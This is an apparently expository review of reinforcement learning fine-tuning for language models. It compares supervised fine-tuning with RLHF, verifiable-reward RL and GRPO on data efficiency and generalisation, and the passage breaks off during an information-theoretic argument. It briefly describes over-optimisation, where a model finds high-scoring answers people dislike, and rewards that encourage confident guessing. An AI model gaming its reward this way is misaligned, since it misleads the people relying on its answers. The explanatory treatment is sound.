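# Sample efficiency and generalisation of reinforcement learning fine-tuning for language models

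## How language models are fine-tuned, and how data use and generalisation are measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It first learns to do this in pretraining, on a huge body of text, most of it from the web. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook RLHF Book (2026) gives the example that a pretrained model asked for the capital of France might respond with a question about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train the model further, on far less data, so that it replies to what people ask. This is called fine-tuning, or post-training, and it has two main forms. The model can imitate example answers, or it can be trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training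 makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Researchers disagree about how much RL achieves with each piece of data and how well its gains hold up on problems unlike those in training. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but some arises because people use "sample efficient" and "generalises" to refer to different quantities.

### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ paired with good answers $y$, written by people or by other models. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. In RL vocabulary the model, seen as this distribution over answers, is the policy. SFT adjusts the weights to lower the loss

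$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each token in the example contributes separately to the weight update. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.15 bits to the loss, while one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits and so has a much larger effect on that update.

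A weakness of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that the model trains only on text it did not write. When it later makes a mistake in its own writing, it has to continue from a passage that no training example covered, and one error can lead to another. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem SFT shares with behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a machine learns by copying an expert's actions.

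### Learning from human preferences

Many requests have no single right answer to imitate, but people can readily tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single number, the score $r(x,y)$, instead of a next token. Finally, the team ran RL on the SFT model, with that score as the reward.

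The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of contests between pairs. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. To fit the reward model, the trainer lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ on pairs in which a person chose $y_c$ over $y_r$. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one.

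The RL stage then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty, scaled by the coefficient $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model from which RL began. (The objective has an exact solution, a reweighted copy of the reference model.) The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without the penalty, RL tends to find answers that score highly but that people would not like, a failure known as over-optimisation.

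### Learning from answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the model's answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version of RLHF that keeps the objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The RLHF Book gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model writes out its reasoning in any form and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a short script gives a reward of 1 if the boxed answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the usual test is whether the program passes a set of unit tests. Individual answers need no human judgement, but someone still has to supply problems with known answers or working tests. The script also checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

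A checker of this sort is harder to exploit than a reward model, so the KL penalty is now used less. *DéjàQ* (2026) still includes it in the RLVR objective, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations remove it by setting $\beta$ to zero. This matters for any theory that attributes RL's behaviour to the penalty.

### How a score changes the weights

The score comes from outside the network, after the model has finished writing, so the trainer cannot trace it back through the calculation as it does with the SFT loss. With the policy gradient, the trainer instead samples an answer, works out which change to the weights would make that answer more likely, and multiplies the change by a number that measures how good the answer was. The answer becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Averaged over many samples, these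 steps point in the direction that raises expected reward. A rollout is one complete sampled answer, and training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the model.

SFT is closely related to RL. Both methods adjust the log-probability of an answer, but SFT takes the answer from the dataset and gives it a fixed weight of one, while RL samples the answer from the model and weights it by the reward. Jiang and colleagues show that SFT can be written as RL with a reward of zero for every answer except the exact reference answer, whose reward is one divided by its current probability. This implied reward is therefore larger when the reference answer is less likely under the model.

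Raw rewards make noisy weights. If every reward is 0 or 1, no answer ever gets a push downwards, and an easy problem gives a success the same credit as a hard one. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on the prompt, and call the remainder the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the policy, and limits how far one batch of rollouts can shift the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and gives each the advantage

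$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's own reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for a problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433 if one divides by the group size when computing the variance, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the sensible steps of an answer that went wrong at the end also get $-0.58$. The advantages sum to zero across the group, since $2 \times 1.73 \approx 6 \times 0.58$.

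If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others -0.38, so rare successes count for more. If all eight or none were correct, every advantage would be zero. A problem that is too easy or too hard therefore uses eight rollouts but contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations, along with the computation needed to sample many rollouts for every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is contested because it gives more weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts receive the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

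### Simpler uses of the same score

A checker or reward model can also be used without RL. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the trainer samples answers, keeps those that pass, and runs SFT on them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed the name in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their procedure samples up to 100 solutions per question from an SFT model, removes any with a wrong final answer or a faulty calculation, and keeps one solution for each distinct list of equations. It then fine-tunes the pretrained model on these solutions and the original data. In the example of eight rollouts, RFT would train on the two correct ones, or on only one if both used the same equations, and discard the other six. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) criticises this loss of information, arguing that the pattern of a model's wrong attempts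 is informative.

Best-of-N sampling involves no training. The model writes N answers to each request, a scorer ranks them, and the user sees the top one. Every request therefore takes the compute needed to generate and score N answers. The scorer must also work on new requests, as reward models and unit tests do. A script that compares answers with known solutions can't score answers to a problem whose solution is unknown.

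*DeepSeekMath* arranges the training methods by where their answers come from and how much weight each answer gets, and the scheme extends easily to best-of-N:

| Method | Source of the answers | Score | Weight on each answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | None | 1 |
| RFT | The SFT model, sampled before training | Checker or reward model | 1 if it passes, 0 if it fails |
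| Online RFT | The current policy | Checker or reward model | 1 if it passes, 0 if it fails |
| GRPO | The current policy | Checker or reward model | Its advantage, positive or negative |
| Best-of-N | The finished model, at every use | Checker or reward model | No training |

SFT and GRPO differ in every column, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference produced the result. Online RFT is a useful middle case because it samples its own answers, as GRPO does, but never penalises the wrong ones.

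All of these training methods can update every weight in the network or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, $BA$, scaled by a constant. The rank $r$, the narrow dimension the two matrices share, limits the capacity of the update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072, under 1% as many. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses a LoRA variant called TinyLoRA, which can shrink the update to a single trainable number. The size of the smallest update that still works is one clue to how much a model learns from RL.

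### Efficient in what?

Sample efficiency is improvement per unit of data, and fine-tuning uses several units at once: human labels (judgements or answers that people supply), prompts (the problems or requests), rollouts (the answers sampled during training) and compute (the processing all of this takes). Prompts and labels need separate counts because some prompts have no labels. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for rankings and 31,000 for RL. The RL prompts had no labels, but the RL stage still depended on human labels because every reward came from a model fitted to the rankings. The number of labels also depends on what counts as one. A contractor who ranks nine answers completes one task but produces 36 pairwise comparisons, which overlap so much that they provide far less information than 36 separate ones.

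RL fine-tuning can use many more rollouts than prompts. *DeepSeekMath* describes RL on around 144,000 questions with 64 sampled outputs each, or about 9.2 million rollouts in a single pass. According to the RLHF Book, RLVR runs may also go over a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas SFT typically makes one or two passes.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of measure can reverse a comparison. One team buys 10,000 worked solutions to algebra problems and runs SFT over them twice. Another takes 100 problems with known final answers and runs GRPO for 200 passes with 16 rollouts per problem. Both reach the same accuracy. The RL team used a hundredth as many prompts and needed only a short answer for each, rather than a full solution. However, it also generated 320,000 rollouts, while the SFT team generated none. At 1,000 tokens per solution, that is 320 million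 tokens against 20 million, before counting the training on those rollouts. The RL run could therefore be accurately described as a hundred times more data-efficient, measured in prompts, or as using sixteen times more tokens.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

An in-distribution test uses new inputs from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs from a different source or of a different kind. The term "generalisation gap" covers a comparison with each:

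- The gap between training examples and new inputs of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues use this one, taking the average reward on the training prompts against the expected reward on fresh prompts from the same distribution. A large gap is a sign of memorisation.
- The gap between new inputs of the familiar kind and inputs of an unfamiliar kind. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) defines its gap this way, as in-distribution accuracy minus OOD accuracy.

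A model that solves 90% of its training problems, 80% of new problems from the same source and 60% of problems from another source has a gap of 10 points by the first definition and 20 by the second. Neither gap measures how accurate the model is. A weaker model that solves 50% of new problems from the same source and 45% of problems from another source has an OOD gap of only 5 points, but it is less accurate on both. A claim that one method "generalises better" should therefore come with the OOD accuracy and the accuracy before fine-tuning.

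The definition of OOD is partly a matter of convention. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* it means harder versions of the training puzzles. *DeepSeekMath* treats two English mathematics benchmarks as in-domain, because its RL questions relate to them, and all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, including mathematics tests in Chinese. Both shifts are smaller than, say, a move from algebra to medical advice. Whether the shift is small or large, good results on familiar inputs do not guarantee good results on new ones. The bound that Zhu and colleagues derive for OOD performance requires a labelled sample from the new distribution.

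Because a model's answers vary from one sample to the next, accuracy also depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes 96% over 64 attempts. Pass@1 and pass@64 can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, one model might always solve half the problems and never the rest, while another solves each problem a quarter of the time. The first has the higher pass@1 (50% against 25%), but the second has the higher pass@64 (nearly 100% against 50%). With a perfect checker, the accuracy of best-of-N sampling equals pass@N.

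### Measuring information

Several of the arguments about RL count information in bits. Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a flip of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has 0.81 bits. A right-or-wrong verdict on a rollout also has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. This limit is the basis of the complaint that RL provides too little information. Researchers also track the entropy of the policy, which falls as the model settles on fewer answers.

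Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, is the amount by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Suppose either of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and a labeller picks the better one 90% of the time. The labeller's choice then conveys 0.53 bits about which is better, out of a possible 1. Mutual information also underlies the term "information bottleneck", which in this field can mean either the limited information the policy receives through reward or a deliberately compressed representation inside a reward model. These are different channels, so evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

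KL divergence, the penalty in the RL objective, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and training raises the policy's probability of giving the right one from 25% to 100%. The policy has then moved $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits from the original, or 1.39 nats with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions in the calculation makes the result infinite, because the original model sometimes gives an answer that the new one never does.

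### Four views

Some researchers think RL generalises better than SFT because a model that practises on its own answers learns the rule behind a task, whereas SFT teaches it the wording of the examples. Sceptics argue that RL must be slow and expensive because it gets too little information, only a single score after a long rollout. Others reply that a little well-targeted information is enough, since the model acquires most of the ability in pretraining and fine-tuning only has to select it. Some researchers instead attribute the difference to the training data, and think SFT on equally good data would do about as well as RL.

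These views are partly compatible, because a signal that carries little information may be enough if the model has little left to learn. They differ on narrower questions. Does RL keep an advantage over SFT when both train on the same data? Where RL does transfer better, is that because the model stays close to its starting point? Does RL give the model new abilities, or make it do reliably what it already did occasionally? How many human labels does preference training need? Does compressing the reward signal help on unfamiliar inputs, or only discard information?

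## The view that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

Proponents of the view that RL generalises better than imitation have to explain why one score at the end of an answer should teach a model more than a complete example of a good answer. This question had puzzled the language researcher Yoav Goldberg for a while, and his *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, April 2023) offers three explanations. He took the one he considered central from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Goldberg uses "RL" for any method in which a model writes its own answers and something outside the model scores them, which includes rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

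### What imitation cannot teach

The simplest explanation is that SFT pushes the model towards the exact text of one answer, even though most questions have many good ones. If the model would have answered "Paris" but the annotator wrote "The capital of France is Paris," SFT makes "Paris" less likely, whereas an RL scorer can accept both. Goldberg never found this argument very convincing, because SFT works well in practice despite this limitation.

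He puts more weight on negative feedback. SFT shows only correct answers, and a learner who sees only examples chosen by someone else can settle on a wrong rule that fits them all. Suppose no addition example involves carrying, like 23 + 45 = 68. A learner could conclude that each column adds up separately. If it could try that rule on 27 + 45, it would answer 612 and find out that it was wrong. In learning theory, a learner that can test its guesses this way is more powerful, but the result transfers imperfectly to language models, because in RL fine-tuning the model chooses its answers while the trainer chooses the questions. If no training problem involves carrying, RL won't expose the mistake either. RL does, however, correct the particular wrong answers the model tends to give.

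The central argument is that SFT teaches a model to assert facts it has not learned. The news site The Decoder reported an example from Schulman's talk, in which a model's pretraining text covered Star Wars but never mentioned *Solo*, the spin-off film about Han Solo. One question-answer pair in the fine-tuning data gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. The model already learned this in pretraining, so the pair strengthens a useful habit of retrieving a fact and stating it. Another pair gives "Solo" as the name of the Han Solo film. Here the model has nothing to retrieve, but SFT raises the probability of the answer anyway. The model may simply memorise the pair, which does no harm. If it generalises, though, it learns to answer questions about unfamiliar films with plausible but invented titles. The annotator wrote a true answer in both cases and could hardly have avoided the problem,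 since nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned.

With RL, the model answers both questions itself. Its answer "Sci-Fi" scores well, but its guesses at the film's title mostly score badly. Schulman thought that models can judge whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. RL can therefore teach the model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, whereas SFT can teach it the phrase but not when to use it.

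Whether this works depends on the reward. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average by answering, so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half. Its expected reward is 0.9 for naming the genre at 95% confidence and −0.9 for guessing the title at 5%. Under the usual RLVR reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns $p$ on average and never does worse than abstaining, so RL with that reward also encourages guessing. Goldberg proposes penalising wrong answers heavily, but warns that the balance is hard to get right. He also notes that if a model never answers "I don't know", RL has nothing to reinforce, so some SFT may have to come first.

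Schulman had doubts about RLHF as OpenAI practised it. The reward model predicted which of two answers people would prefer, not how much more correct the better one was, and labellers often lacked the information to check a claim. The evidence available in 2023 also fit the argument poorly. Goldberg's post reports no experiments, and a commenter on it pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results the SFT models invented facts less often than the models further trained with RL. Another commenter replied that those results pooled several model sizes and that SFT did better only at the largest.

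### Recovering from one's own errors

The worry that an SFT model's errors will lead to further errors comes from older research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) is part of this research.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound, due to Ross and Bagnell. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, it can fall short of the expert's total reward by an amount of order $\epsilon H^2$, up to a maximum of $H$. In a task of 100 steps with a 0.1% error rate and one point for each correct step, a learner that recovers immediately from every mistake loses 0.1 points on average. If the first mistake instead makes every later step wrong too, a mistake at step 1 loses 100 points,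 a mistake at step 2 loses 99, and so on, for an average loss of about 5. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first learner's average loss and nearly quadruples the second's.

A remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the learner act, has an expert label the situations it reached with the correct action, and retrains it on all the data collected so far. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger's main advantage as teaching the learner to recover from past mistakes. On-policy RL offers similar practice, because rollouts contain the model's own errors and those that recover receive higher rewards. However, the model receives only a score, not the correct action that DAgger's expert would supply.

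Later theory weakens the argument. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the $H^2$ growth, even if it can query the expert. Practice helps when mistakes are recoverable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) gives a bound for DAgger in which $\mu H$ replaces $H^2$, where $\mu$ is an upper limit on the reward lost through a single mistake. A model working through algebra can often recover, since it can notice a sign error and redo the line.

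The other challenge concerns imitation itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses copying with the log loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, $\pi^\star$ the expert, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

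The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's complete runs differ from the expert's. The right side does not include the length of the task, so when the expert is deterministic, long answers alone should not cause SFT to fail unless $|\Pi|$ grows with length. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the demonstrations. Experiments are needed to determine whether RL performs better when the problems change.

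### New rules and new scenery

The experiment people cite most for this view is from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads both text and images, on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules or appearance.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model is given four playing cards and must use each card's value once in an expression equal to 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt states the rule each time. One of the paper's example hands is an ace, a three, a king and a six. With the king as 10, the expression 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 makes 24. With the king as 13, the same expression makes 33, so the model must produce a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

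In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written instructions through city streets. It is trained to give turns as compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast", and tested on relative directions, such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks come in a text version and an image version. The visual tests keep the same rules, but a model trained on black suits sees red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York navigates a benchmark of 18 routes in nine cities worldwide.

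The team first trained the model with SFT, then made two copies. They gave one copy more SFT on expert answers and trained the other with RL, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a program that checked its answers. Both copies received the same amount of computation. The table gives their percentage scores on the OOD tests.

| OOD test | What it counts | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
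|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | Hands solved | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | Hands solved | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text, new directions | Correct steps | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | Correct steps | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | Hands solved | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | Routes | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

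RL raised every score and SFT lowered every one, but the size of RL's gains varied widely. After RL, the model still failed 85% of hands under the new card values. In navigation with images and new directions, the model completed no more than 1% of routes after either method, because a single wrong step fails the route. RL's result in the new city is the most impressive, well above the previous best of 44.0%, but the percentages match 3 routes out of 18 initially, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT.

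SFT's score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, far below the 17% or so that a model would get by choosing at random among the six actions the new rule allows. This suggests that the model kept answering in its old way more than that it couldn't navigate. Chu and colleagues show a failure of this kind in an overtrained SFT model, which kept applying the training rule whatever the prompt said. Ignoring a rule in the prompt is a failure to generalise, but a narrower one than losing the ability to navigate.

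The training formats also differed. RL used the same format as the test, which allows up to five attempts at a hand, with a message from the checker after each failure, and counts a hand as solved if any attempt succeeds. SFT used single correct replies. With one attempt per hand, RL improved OOD success by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten. To test whether the format explained SFT's failure, the team ran SFT on the text card game with examples that included errors and checker messages, and performance on the new rule still fell. This is decent evidence that the format doesn't explain the failure, although it covers only one of the tasks.

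The comparison is less clean for the image version of the card game, because SFT never matched RL there even under the training rule, and ten further runs with other settings did not change this. Chu and colleagues also report that RL improved the model's card recognition as a by-product of its better generalisation. But their reward deducted 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards, so they were training recognition directly.

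RL also needed SFT. When the team applied RL to the original Llama model, every run on the text card game failed because the model rambled and the checker could find no answer to score. A little SFT fixed the output format and made RL possible, but RL could not restore the performance of the navigation model after too much SFT. The need for SFT depends on the starting model. Chu and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 started from a different model and succeeded without SFT.

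### From mathematics to everything else

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer across a much larger shift than a change of card values, from mathematics to tasks such as coding, medical questions and conversation. They tested more than 20 published models trained for reasoning and found that those trained with RL generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some. Published models differ in many ways besides the training method, so the team also trained their own.

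They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept those with correct final answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, and another on solutions from its non-thinking mode. For RL, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with only the correct final answers. Each figure below is a percentage averaged over four benchmarks.

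| Benchmarks | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but its four individual scores average 51.0. The 44.1 is recalculated in the same way.)

RL and SFT on thinking-mode solutions reached similar accuracy in mathematics, but they differed greatly on non-reasoning tasks (bottom row), where the base model's score fell by more than half after SFT and rose by 7.5 points after RL. One cause is that the SFT model had learned to deliberate about everything. In one of the paper's examples, it was asked to write a short resignation email and repeatedly used words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". RL also changed the model's output much less. On one mathematics benchmark,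 the RL model's KL divergence from the base model was 0.084, compared with 0.372 for SFT on non-thinking solutions.

The evidence is weaker for other reasoning tasks. Most of the improvement comes from one planning benchmark, on which the base model scored 10.7% and all three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. The models were trained only on mathematics, so much of this jump probably comes from answering in the expected form. The benchmark also distorts the paper's measure of transfer, the Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics. SFT on non-thinking solutions scores 741.5 for other reasoning and RL only 79.6, mainly because the SFT model improved so little in mathematics, so the accuracies are a better guide to transfer than the index.

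The two models trained on the same questions but not the same solutions, although Huan and colleagues call this a comparison on identical data. The SFT model copied the reasoning of a different, larger model, while the RL model learned from its own. The choice of solutions alone made a big difference, since switching the teacher to thinking mode raised the SFT model's mathematics average by 17.5 points, over four times the gap between the better SFT model and the RL model.

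### New combinations of familiar parts

A third kind of test measures whether a model can recombine things it has already learned. Someone who understands "jump twice" and "turn left" should understand "jump twice and turn left" without having seen the whole phrase. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared SFT and GRPO on four such benchmarks, which involve translating sentences into commands, logical formulas or database queries. Both methods used the same correct outputs. SFT trained the model to imitate them token by token, while the simplest version of GRPO gave it a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

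RL did better than SFT on every test with both models, usually by a few points. On commands longer than any in training, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11.9% with SFT to 18.5% with RL. It rose from 77.4% to 81.5% on one set of queries that differed strongly from the training set, and only from 91.0% to 91.4% on an easier set. A more detailed reward, with partial credit for the right parts or the right structure, helped little more overall, although it raised accuracy on the long commands to 23.4%.

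Fu and Liu also counted how often the three-token sequences in wrong answers had appeared in the training outputs, excluding any that were also in the correct answer. The SFT models' errors contained more of the common sequences, which fits the idea that imitation makes a model more likely to reuse familiar phrases.

Another result makes it less clear that RL taught the models to compose. With ten attempts at the long commands, the SFT model and the RL model trained with the simple reward both solved 23.8%. The SFT model could already produce the right answers, and RL made them more likely on the first attempt. As in the card game, RL trained stably only after a period of SFT, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, which also required eight rollouts per input.

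### Small tasks and unequal data

Card games, simplified commands and fixed street routes let researchers change one rule at a time, but they have little practical use. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) tested a practical task, translating Swiss laws. They trained three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on about 18,000 sentence pairs, using the same pairs for SFT and RL. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the smallest model scored 77.1 before training, 76.5 after ordinary SFT and 79.5 after RL. The largest scored 82.5, 82.5 and 83.1. RL scored higher than SFT each time, but the test sentences came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment did not test transfer. The gains are also hard to interpret, because COMET correlated only weakly with a legal expert's ratings (0.24), and the measure used as the RL reward barely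 correlated with them (0.05).

None of these experiments used human preferences as the reward, so their results may not carry over to RLHF. They also do not show how much of RL's advantage comes from the reward and how much from training on the model's own answers. Chu and colleagues and Huan and colleagues both compared RL with SFT on answers from an outside source and did not test a middle case such as online RFT, so they cannot separate the two effects. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better but looks for the cause in the data, and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

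## The view that reinforcement learning gets too little information

In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, RL did better than SFT even though the model got only one verdict on each answer. Sceptics doubt that this can continue as tasks get longer, because the model has to write more text for each verdict. They start by counting the bits of information in a verdict.

### What a pass or fail can tell a model

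Suppose the right answer to a question is a single token, and the model gives it probability $p$. If the trainer shows the model the answer, as in SFT, the model gets $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the trainer only marks the model's own guess, a pass is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits and a fail is worth $-\log_2(1-p)$. Passes occur with probability $p$, so the average value of a mark is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

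This is the binary entropy of $p$, and it is the most that a pass/fail reward can provide.

| Model's chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass/fail mark, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

If a guess has a 1% chance of passing, a pass gives the model 6.6 bits of information, but 99 guesses in 100 fail, and each failure gives only 0.014 bits. If the chance is one in 100,000, the model needs 100,000 guesses on average to get one pass. The pass/fail results of all those guesses together give about 18 bits, barely more than the model would get from seeing the answer once.

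On average, the mark can't be more informative than the answer, because anyone who knows the answer can also mark the guess. The formulas give a higher value for the mark above 50% because they compare an average for the mark with one particular outcome for the answer. At $p = 0.9$, those values are 0.47 bits for the mark and 0.15 for the answer.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used this comparison to argue that RL is efficient only in a narrow range. Based on the scaling laws for pretraining, he assumed that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from one success in 100,000 to near-certain success then takes five such stages. A mark provides less than half a bit of information throughout the first four stages, and less than 0.002 bits throughout the first. RL looks competitive over about half the range of pass rates on a linear scale, but only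 at the very end on a logarithmic scale.

Learning is also erratic when successes are rare. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight rollouts, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer and contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. An occasional success then produces a large update.

This makes it important to start RL from a capable model and choose problems of the right difficulty. A trainer can order problems from easy to hard (a curriculum) so that the pass rate stays near 50% as the model improves. In games, self-play does this automatically, since an opponent of equal strength wins about half the time. But the success of self-play in Go isn't clear evidence for pass/fail rewards, because AlphaGo Zero also learned to match the move probabilities that its own search produced, which gives far more information than a win or a loss.

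Another of Patel's remedies is to estimate the final reward partway through an answer, as the second network in PPO does. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs on tasks that included mathematics and long sessions at a computer terminal. PPO generally led when batches were small, and when compute was limited, its extra network improved results enough to justify the compute it used. GRPO caught up as batches grew. This fits the idea that a denser signal helps most when rollouts are scarce.

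But a pass rate of 50% doesn't guarantee an informative signal, because entropy is only an upper limit on the information a signal carries. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about human comparisons. Labellers may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because the labellers paid little attention. An inattentive label has an entropy of 1 bit but reveals almost nothing about which answer is better.

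### Bits per token

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared this information with the compute needed to get it. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has learned the language can predict most of that information from the preceding tokens. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, about 3 bits per token remain to be learned.

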